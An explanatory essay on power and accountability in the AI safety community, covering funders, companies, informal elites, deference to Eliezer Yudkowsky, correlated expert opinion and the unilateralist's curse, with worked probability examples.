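# Internal governance and independent checks in AI safety organisations and communities

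## Who holds influence in AI safety, and what can check it

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders, company staff and campaigners who work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. It has no membership list or elected officers. Many members know one another through friendship, marriage or past work, and a few people and organisations strongly influence what the rest believe, study and get paid to do. The community's internal governance depends mainly on who holds this influence, whether anyone can find out how they use it, and whether anyone can stop them.

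### Where the community came from

Most early members of the AI safety community came from two movements, rationalism and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum about how to reason well, where much of the first writing on AI risk appeared. Its best-known author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to do the most good. They began largely with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and later made AI one of their top priorities. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, they account for a small part of the world's work on global health or animal welfare but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up early. Universities mostly stayed away. David Krueger,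 an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

LessWrong nearly faded out. Its activity in 2015 was a fraction of its peak, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation with wider projects, so even the community's public forum is run by full-time staff.

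By 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety, according to a count that probably misses many academics. A little over half did technical research, and the others worked on policy and advocacy. Some work at the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, or at outside evaluators such as METR, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. A training programme called MATS pairs newcomers with mentors. Governments have also set up bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

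The philosophers and forum writers who once made up AI safety now share the field with states and very rich companies. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history built on 323 dated events, attributes 56% of the events between 2005 and 2013 to researchers. From 2024 to mid-2026 their share is 29%, against 26% for industry and 24% for government, and Anthropic has more connections than any other organisation. One person gathered the events and searched the recent years more thoroughly than the early ones, so the figures are rough at best, but the direction of the change is hard to doubt.

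AI safety shares less with its nearest neighbour, AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by automated systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and more than 80% of the collaborations in them stay within one field or the other. The people in AI ethics who are best placed to find fault with AI safety research therefore seldom work with those who write it.

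### Four sources of influence

Some people have influence because of their ideas. Yudkowsky runs no AI company and controls no large fund, yet many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to enter the field. He has no authority over them, but his influence spreads as readers adopt his view of the problem and teach it to others.

Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. A funder that large can influence nonprofits without instructing them, because those that need funding to survive have a strong reason to guess what it would like and propose that.

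Companies can offer jobs, and those jobs bring access to information. Krueger described a widespread feeling that anyone who wants to study the most advanced models has to work in industry, because outsiders can't access them. The feeling is partly wrong, since some company employees report having little more access than academics, but it still draws people into industry. Anthropic is the clearest example, because both working there and having turned down a job there carry prestige in the community.

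Formal office is the remaining source of influence, and the easiest to see. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The government gave him his authority there by appointing him and can end it by appointing somebody else, but no comparable procedure can end an admired essayist's influence.

One person can draw on several of these at once. Before he took office, Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer argued that such ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, family or career reason to decide on something other than the merits. It did not allege that he had done anything wrong, and its sources generally thought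 that people handle these ties in good faith.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of influence is at work. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, became very fashionable in the field. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. The grantmaking half of that claim looks doubtful. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists only about $1 million in grants earmarked for interpretability, while the yearly number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Earmarked grants leave out general support and everything companies spend on their own staff, so money may have mattered in other ways. But the pattern fits better with researchers copying a company's interests than with a funder paying for a research agenda.

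### Leaders without a title

A 2026 LessWrong post drew on these observations to argue that the effective altruism (EA) and AI safety movements no longer recognise anyone as their leader. They once looked to figures such as Yudkowsky, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. According to the post, the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor, made people wary of moral authorities, but they still find leaders because they want direction, advice and someone to take responsibility.

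The post's first example is Coefficient Giving, which never asked to lead but supplies more than half of the field's funding by the author's estimate. The second is Anthropic, whose public statements shape what many people think AI safety is, and the research it endorses becomes popular. The third is Constellation, a research centre that started as a group of friends in one office. People from Redwood, METR, Anthropic and Coefficient Giving mix in its network, and many people the author had spoken to felt that this group decides which work is fashionable and who counts as legitimate. The author, who had spent time both inside and outside that network, wrote that its influence spreads through conversations with the right people over lunch and chance meetings on the way to the elevators.

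None of this required anyone to conspire, and the author thought that most of the people concerned had earned their standing with good work. The author objected that nobody had granted them this power, so nobody could revoke it. Journalists and the public also pick spokespeople for a movement that never chose any, and both sides come to resent it.

The post credits this reasoning to *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972), a feminist essay about the women's liberation movement, many of whose groups refused on principle to have leaders or rules. Freeman argued that no group can be structureless, because people who meet for any length of time, for any purpose, will divide up tasks and power somehow. In her view, banning formal structure only keeps that division informal, which benefits those who know the unwritten rules.

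Freeman describes an elite as friends who also happen to do politics together. They consult one another, listen to one another more closely than to outsiders, and share news among themselves before anyone else hears it. If the wider group has set up no other channels of communication, theirs is the only one, and outsiders have to stay on good terms with them to get anything done. The friends may behave very responsibly, but the wider group cannot compel them to: "Their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away." Freeman thought formal rules would stop the friends from having predominant control and give everybody else some means of attacking it, though she did not expect rules to dissolve the friendships. Her remedies included delegating specific tasks to people who must answer to those who chose them, rotating those tasks, and spreading information to everyone as often as possible.

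In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), Cathy Levine granted that Freeman wrote the essay in good faith but called it destructive because she thought it distorted and maligned the leaderless groups it described.

Freeman's case carries over only partly to AI safety. She complained that elites chose members by background, personality and free time, not competence. The LessWrong author says nearly the opposite about Redwood and METR, whose people gained influence largely through their research. Her argument about friendship and information applies much better, and there is some independent evidence for it. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers and 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter who most often link otherwise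 distant colleagues. Commenters objected that 200 hand-picked papers is a small sample, and that fellowship programmes which borrow mentors from elsewhere could distort the results. Writing papers together also involves much less than running a movement. Still, a few people who move between institutions seem to hold the network together.

The post proposed explicit, formal leadership and more people to vet grants. Its author feared that without good formal leaders the movement might end up with a bad one. One reader replied with a sketch of an elected body with a narrow mandate, short terms and seats for different factions. Another cited the biblical prophet Samuel, who warned the Israelites what a king would do to them. The most damaging reply was that the movement's members disagree too sharply to share a leadership. Some want to halt or ban the development of advanced AI, while others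 take jobs at the companies developing it in order to make it safer, and it is hard to imagine a president whom both groups would accept.

Freeman's argument is also hard to apply here because she wrote for groups whose members could meet in a room and vote. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving already have formal structures, with boards, budgets and lawyers. Their leaders are accountable, but not to the AI safety community. A community president could speak for the members but could not remove a director of Anthropic or redirect a grant.

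The gap is also widening. The post's author expected a stock market listing by Anthropic to bring a lot of money into the field and shape it further. The listing came in November 2026 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Much of that may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even a small share of the money would far exceed the grants that AI safety groups now rely on. Anthropic already had influence through the jobs it offers and the information it holds, and its founders and staff may soon also be the field's largest donors.

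### What counts as an independent check

The objections weaken the post's remedy more than its diagnosis. If powerful people in AI safety will keep their positions without being elected, it is more useful to ask who could catch them in a mistake or a broken promise and make sure there are consequences. An independent check is a person or body that meets four conditions.

An effective check on influence has **access to information**. Someone who sees only what an organisation chooses to publish can test its arguments but not its conduct. In the co-authorship study, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below the leading universities as collaborators, which suggests that few outsiders see their research from within.

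It has **freedom to publish** what it finds. One former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts before release. He said most of their comments were about how the work would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. If this one person's account is right, the review process prevented some research from being done.

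An effective check has the **power to impose consequences**, such as a dismissal, a lost grant, a delayed product, a fine, or good candidates deciding to work elsewhere. If a check lacks this power, an organisation can read an accurate criticism, agree with it and change nothing.

And it has **no dependence** on the body it checks, whether for money, work, access or friendship. Transformer is an awkward case because its article criticises a field that depends largely on grants from Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. The article discloses this and its criticism is plain, but readers can't know what a publication with other funders would have added.

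These conditions pull against each other. The people who know most about an organisation usually work for it, and those who owe it nothing tend to know little. The main kinds of check each give up something different:

- **Boards** can usually demand records and dismiss a chief executive. They also rely on that executive for much of what they know, sometimes owe him their seats, and rarely publish anything.
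- **Staff who speak out** have seen things first-hand, but they risk their salary, shares and future references, and some have signed contracts that forbid criticism.
- **Funders** can ask hard questions and withhold the next grant. This works on a small nonprofit and hardly at all on a company worth $1.5 trillion. A funder may also have friends among its grantees, and it needs checking in its turn.
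- **Outside evaluators** can test a model before the public sees it, though generally on terms the company has agreed to, and they seldom have the power to stop a release.
- **Public criticism** on forums and in the press comes from people who may depend on no one involved. It often lacks inside information, and it costs its target little unless readers, employees or regulators act on it.

A combination of these checks can do what none of them does alone, as when an employee gives documents to a journalist and a regulator then opens an inquiry. But this requires several people to act in turn, and any of them may decide that it is someone else's job.

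This leaves members of the community with three practical questions. The first is when to challenge a person or organisation that most colleagues trust, given that the trusted party often does know more. The second is how an outsider can judge whether a thinker, company or funder deserves that trust without waiting for a scandal. The third is how much dissent a community loses when it agrees on a plan, a message or a common source of money. This last question is related to Freeman's warning that a movement which spreads its power as thinly as possible, so that nobody can dominate, also ensures that it gets very little done.

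## Deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to build a superhuman AI before he tried to stop others from building one. In the late 1990s he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and wipe out humanity by default, and he wanted a superintelligence to come first and prevent this. According to AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), this belief was a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to see superintelligence itself as the danger, because he thought it would probably kill everyone unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise that worry.

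Many people who came to share Yudkowsky's worry about AI also adopted his view of what to do about it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, describes his own case in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, he gave a long argument about how it would reveal which kinds of AI are possible and how to set their values. He still thinks the argument is true and useful, but he wishes he had first said that he worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some maths. He suspects that the whole field inherited Yudkowsky's preferences in this way, and so put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds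 of thinking.

Admirers can overstate how far Yudkowsky's influence reached. Some effective altruists who commented on Garfinkel's essay had learned from the psychologist Philip Tetlock or the economist Bryan Caplan to put probabilities on their beliefs, and one commenter had never read Yudkowsky's main essays.

### Believing someone and following someone

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes two reasons for adopting another person's view in place of one's own. **Epistemic deferring** happens when people think the other person is better placed to know, as a patient does with a doctor. **Deferring to authority** happens because of a formal or social agreement, as when a programmer builds the lead designer's version while privately preferring another. The programmer gives up some control over her actions but not over her beliefs.

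Epistemic deferring and deferring to authority are both useful. Epistemic deferring fails when people pick the wrong expert, or when too little information passes between them and the expert. In Cotton-Barratt's extreme case, someone who has read an article guesses what its author would say about a new situation, with no communication between them. Most people who defer to Yudkowsky have never met him, so they are close to this position. Deferring to authority fails when people stay in an arrangement they ought to leave.

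One kind of deference can easily turn into another. An employee who works on the boss's assumptions every day may start to believe them. A newcomer may adopt a famous person's opinion to gain acceptance and sincerely describe this as respect for expertise. The famous person has little reason to object, since it is pleasant when others seem to have reached the same conclusions independently.

Yudkowsky's position made this slide likely. MIRI employed some of the people who deferred to him, and their job included working on its research agenda but not believing in it. Nobody outside MIRI had agreed to follow him, but his writing covered both how dangerous AI was and what to do about it, and readers could easily accept his views on both together. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has often warned against too much of it.

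Cotton-Barratt's remedy is more open authority. He thinks effective altruists dislike giving orders, so they coordinate by pressing one another to believe the same things. In his view, this works less well than giving orders and does more damage to people's judgement. He would rather people took jobs on plans they only half believe in and said so. His argument resembles Freeman's point that a group without formal power still has informal power.

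### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The first prominent outside challenge to the institute came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, an organisation that advises donors on where to give. In a post published by GiveWell (2010), he wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, but that he would attend its annual conference and might change his mind. The next year, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff and asked for a list of everything the institute was doing. The first item was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. A supporter later complained that his main interviewee ran a summer programme and could not speak for the institute's finances.

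Karnofsky (2012) published his full critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. He wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, that the work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely, and that the institute's structure and staff did not suit the task. He also complained that it had few impressive endorsements and resisted feedback that might have shown it to be mistaken.

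Karnofsky's best-known objection was about "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps: it plans a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. He thought the institute had argued that an AI acting on its own goals would be deadly, but had neglected the possibility that people would build advanced AI as a source of answers instead. Yudkowsky and the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that tool AI would have safety problems of its own.

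Karnofsky also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity makes a charity worth funding. The institute's representatives did not rely on that argument and said that donors should support the institute only if it had a strong case and worked effectively. But Karnofsky (2016) later wrote that most of the supporters he had met did rely on it. Outsiders who know an organisation only through its supporters can therefore misjudge the quality of its reasoning.

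The institute took the criticism well. Muehlhauser read a draft and responded that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky printed this response at the top of the critique and counted it in the institute's favour. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser added that the institute was already "undergoing comprehensive changes". Within a year it had given up its conference and its old name, and as MIRI it concentrated on mathematical research. The critique was not the only cause, since the new management had started earlier, but it led to a public admission and gave donors a list of problems against which to measure progress.

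Karnofsky was the one who changed his mind about the risk from AI. He came to take it seriously and wrote an account of why he had once dismissed it. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which gave money to MIRI, and now works at Anthropic. A donor who deferred to him on everything in 2012 would have had a sound view of MIRI's management and, by Karnofsky's own later judgement, a poor view of the risk from AI.

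### Research that outsiders could not read

Although Muehlhauser had promised clearer public argument, MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Nate Soares, by then its executive director, gave several reasons. An insight into how to make AI understandable might also help someone build more powerful AI. Researchers would think more freely if they could share an idea with a colleague before working out whether it was safe to publish. MIRI also wanted to spend its time doing research rather than explaining it.

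These are sensible reasons, and other fields keep dangerous findings secret too. But outsiders can hardly test the claim that a result is too dangerous to publish without seeing it. They could still judge MIRI's published essays, but not whether the new work was going well, justified MIRI's budget, or supported its leaders' growing pessimism. MIRI deserves credit for reporting at the end of 2020 that this research had made only limited progress, but its donors learned of the trouble when MIRI chose to tell them. An organisation in this position can show its work in confidence to a few outside researchers, though it still chooses who they are.

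Secrecy also makes it hard for people to know what they are deferring to. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay thought that people defer to Yudkowsky partly because he refers to complicated internal models that he often doesn't explain. Once MIRI had unpublished research, readers could imagine that it contained the missing explanation. Even the range of opinion inside MIRI was unclear. Only five people who identified themselves as MIRI researchers answered an anonymous survey about AI risk. A member of MIRI's staff said in the same discussion that he was very unsure how many of the researchers thought catastrophe was more than 90% likely.

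### Garfinkel's list of forecasts

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", in which he said that humanity was almost certain to lose to misaligned AI and could only hope to lose with some dignity. The essay alarmed many readers. Garfinkel thought that it contained no substantial new argument and that the alarm therefore showed how many people simply trusted Yudkowsky. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had already explained his reasons in hundreds of thousands of words of published conversations. Someone else answered that few people would have read them, since they were very long and had no summaries.

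Garfinkel used six examples to argue that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He did not ask anyone to ignore Yudkowsky.

| Yudkowsky's position | Garfinkel's objection | Defenders' reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and by default cause extinction | It did not arrive | He was about 20 and has disavowed his writing from that period |
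| 2001: his team's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team built no such AI | He called it only a guess |
| 2008: a small team with little computing power could write an AI that improves itself and soon takes over | Progress has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data | A sudden jump may still come |
| Early 2010s: the arguments justify roughly a 50% chance of doom | They had large gaps and leaned on a sudden take-off | The basic case does not need a take-off within days |
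| 2016: theorems about consistent choice help to show that advanced AI is dangerous | Later analysis found that they imply little or nothing about real AI systems | He never rested the case on the theorems alone |
| He has not publicly reckoned with this record | Readers cannot tell what he learned from it | He has admitted the early errors and still holds the later views |

Only the first two forecasts have clearly failed. The third comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky called it plausible during the debate that the economy could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But Garfinkel's footnote quotes Yudkowsky saying that this "doesn't sound right" except for the last stretch, after an AI already has nanotechnology. Hanson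 made mistakes too. He praised a project to write human knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky has claimed that his views held up better than Hanson's, but that is hard to accept when it comes to how much computing power and data would matter.

Garfinkel was unusually open about the weaknesses of his list. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He had not read some of the works in full, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. Yudkowsky had not had time to check the draft. After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it, and that he might remove the example about theorems. He still believed that the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident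 predictions. His openness helps, but works he had not read in full are a weak basis for publicly criticising somebody's judgement.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the oldest examples to digging up a school essay, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. He also pointed to a passage that he read as Yudkowsky admitting to having been badly wrong when young, before learning about cognitive biases or the value of stating a range of probabilities. Garfinkel answered that few people write a school essay and then found an institute to act on it. In a further reply under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he defended his use of old forecasts by saying that those are the ones with reasonably clear outcomes.

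He is right about that, but a list of failed predictions can only show that a person makes a certain kind of mistake. To know how often they make it, we also need to count their successful predictions, and Yudkowsky has made his hard to count. He has said that naming particular years is harmful, and he has declined to turn his intuitions about timing into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. He may well be right about his own mind, but this leaves outsiders with few predictions they can score.

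Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection. He argued that people who open up a new subject make large claims, some of which will be wrong ("a mixed track record is the price of entry"), and that cautious people look better mainly because they have said less. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he wanted people to correct for this and still take his worldview seriously. In his example, the value of a research organisation depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and everyone else thinks is 10% likely. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces a combined estimate of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. Even this much deference only doubles the organisation's estimated value, and Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely change a grant decision in so uncertain a field.

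Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this badly understated the effect. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, so the value of that work falls 10,000-fold. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the value falls by less than half. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still cut the value 20-fold. Shah's example seems decisive for anyone who has to divide money between causes, but Ngo's advice is better for a researcher looking for ideas worth pursuing, because an overconfident person can still have good ideas.

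### How many opinions there really are

One commenter tried to avoid relying on Yudkowsky's record by arguing that the views of Nate Soares, who became director of MIRI, should count as well, since Soares had entered the field much later, seemed just as capable, and had reached much the same conclusions. Someone replied that a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky would be unlikely to get that job.

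Statistics can show how much this matters. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and their errors all have the same variance, *v*. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of *v*/*n*, so a large crowd is very accurate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting this equal to *v*/*k* gives *k*, the number of independent people whose average would be just as good:

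*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 people and a correlation of 0.5, *k* is 50 / 25.5, or about two. Adding another 950 equally correlated people barely raises *k*, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is two. With a correlation of 0.1, *k* for the original 50 people is between eight and nine.

Nobody has measured *r* for opinions about AI risk, and real people differ in skill. Agreement doesn't prove copying, since people also agree when the evidence is good. But errors can be correlated even if nobody consciously defers, because people have read the same essays and talked to the same friends. Averaging people's estimates also doesn't remove a bias they share. Garfinkel suspected that people who spend years on AI risk tend to be those who found the arguments convincing, which could push the whole group's estimates too high.

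Copying other people's views does the least harm when everyone can see it. Suppose five thinkers reach their views independently and ten people copy each of them. The 50 copied opinions carry only as much evidence as five independent ones. Listeners who know who copied whom can count each thinker once, but others will see a consensus of 50.

### Saying when one defers

Benson-Tilsen accepts that people will go on deferring, because nobody can become an expert on every question that matters to them. He wants them to defer openly, by saying "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X". Others can then check whether Yudkowsky does think X, and argue with his reasons. Benson-Tilsen would apply this to the widespread belief that AGI is less than a decade away, whose critics, he complains, now have to argue with "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". He considers the belief somewhat overconfident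 and less of a consensus than it looks.

The proposal takes almost no effort, and Cotton-Barratt had recommended something similar. He thought chains of deference do particular harm when nobody knows they exist. A person at the end of a chain has little contact with whoever first had the idea, and may keep repeating it after that person has dropped it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on LessWrong since its early days, objected that Benson-Tilsen had let the followers off too lightly. In his view Yudkowsky had made several plain strategic errors:

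- He aimed to win by building safe AI himself, without enough concern that this would inspire others to build AI too.
- He thought that a small team could win such a race while also carrying the burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected faster progress than the problems allowed, even in decision theory, which remains far from solved.
- He wrote in a very confident style and did not push back when people deferred to him too much.
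- He concentrated on AI taking over because its goals are wrong, and neglected other ways in which AI could end in disaster.

Wei Dai said he had argued against these errors in posts and comments at the time. Anyone planning a career in AI risk could have studied such questions first and had no need to defer. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to a strategy but less good at choosing one, and that people had trusted his choices because he had explained the background well.

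Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take up a whole career, and that he could not have mastered them when he was starting out. He still considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, and this worried him more, because deferring even to the best person had gone badly. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, and he said that his salary from MIRI had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. Wei Dai conceded that he had partly misread the post, and Benson-Tilsen banned him from commenting on his posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension", a description that he later withdrew as unfair.

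Wei Dai is persuasive about people who had been in the field for years, but less so about newcomers, who would have met his objections among dozens of others and had no easy way to tell that his were the good ones. *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) suggests that people should defer less as they learn more, which is a sensible rule for both groups. Under that rule, a student could reasonably have adopted Yudkowsky's strategy out of deference in 2010, but by 2020 they should have been able to defend it or else given it up. Benson-Tilsen's habit of announcing deference would also help, because somebody who has to keep saying "mainly because Yudkowsky thinks so" will eventually notice how long they have been deferring.

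### Why doubts stay private

Both remedies assume that people who disagree with a leader will say so openly. Often they don't, and fear of punishment is only part of the reason. Somebody who finds a famous researcher's work sloppy may have read only a little of it, may be unable to explain the complaint clearly, or may think it too minor to justify upsetting anyone. Many leaders already find it stressful to post on a public forum. So people quietly stop reading the researcher.

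Each person who keeps quiet about their criticisms may be acting sensibly, but newcomers hear only the praise and conclude that the community reveres its leaders more than it does. Outsiders who distrust those leaders draw the same conclusion and trust the community less. Older members are less likely to make this mistake, partly because some of them remember the leaders as ordinary students.

More frequent attacks on leaders would probably drive some of them off the forums. Public disagreement between leaders would do less harm. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, for example, had a long public exchange about whether people now live at the most influential time in history, and newcomers who read it could not defer to both men. When experienced members recommend a thinker to someone new, they can similarly mention one thing they believe the thinker got wrong.

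## The argument for following the group, and AI safety's public message

Some people stay quiet on principle. If most of their colleagues think a step would do harm, they conclude that their own judgement is probably mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a mathematical argument for doing this. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them acts, so harmful acts happen too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

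### How one optimist decides for everyone

In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build a biological weapon or defend against one. Everyone in the group means well, and most think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known, so his opinion alone decides the outcome.

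Something similar happened in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century it had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They became the country's most hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model behind these stories is short. Suppose *N* people can each carry out an act that affects everybody. Its true value is *V*, which is negative if the act does harm. Nobody knows *V*, so each person estimates it, and each estimate equals *V* plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's. People act if their estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, one person wrongly carries out a harmful act with probability

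*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of the *N* people does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge wrongly acts only when her error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. Five judges all hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With fifteen judges, at least one acts 93% of the time.

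Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate gets further above the truth, and the highest estimate decides what happens. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder often pays too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the other participants in an auction may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item. Similarly, the people who considered an act and rejected it may be numerous and hard to see.

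The 93% figure depends on the fifteen judges being independent. If their errors are correlated, as can happen when people defer to Yudkowsky, the curse is weaker, but a majority vote is also less reliable.

The curse can also apply when one person can block something good. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If an act with a true value of +1 needs the consent of five judges, and each judge wrongly refuses 16% of the time, the act goes ahead only 42% of the time.

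### Discussing, voting and deferring

The obvious remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sometimes they can't, because they don't know who else could act or because sharing the information would be dangerous. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.

Someone deciding alone can allow for the curse by assuming she is the most optimistic person in the group and asking what the act would then be worth. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the values of possible acts and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two people can act, each should do so only when her estimate is above 0.54. If four can, the threshold is 1. A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, similarly argues that the curse is a problem only for people who ignore their situation when they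 act alone. But real people seldom know how many others are considering the same act, and usually can't put a number on its value.

The paper's remaining remedy is for people to act as the group decides even when they still disagree, or "comply in action, defy in thought". They can do this by following existing laws and customs, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed its safety, and a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines for resuming it. The paper also considers letting the tallest person decide, which would work fairly well because tall people are no more optimistic than short ones.

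The choice of rule makes a large difference. With five judges and the same errors as before, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | A harmful act (−1) goes ahead | A good act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | About 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting seems to work very well here, but someone has to decide who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an act harmful may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the ability will favour the act. For example, a vote among companies able to build the most powerful AI models would leave out everyone who declined to start such a company because they thought it too dangerous.

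History also counts against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made the past better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle.

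They have three answers. We may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. A vote that included the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. And people in the past may have been so afraid of authority that the curse usefully pushed them towards acting. The last is the best, but it means people should follow the group only where its members are too ready to act alone, and the formula doesn't show whether they are.

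### When sharing less helps a group learn

Bostrom and colleagues treat people's estimates as fixed. But people often discover what an act is worth only by trying it, and if everybody defers to the majority, nobody will try it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) illustrates the danger with four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one.

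The four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose it really is better, but each of them gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. All four hear both results and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, which lowers their probabilities to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody uses the new treatment, so the group gets no more evidence about it and never returns to it.

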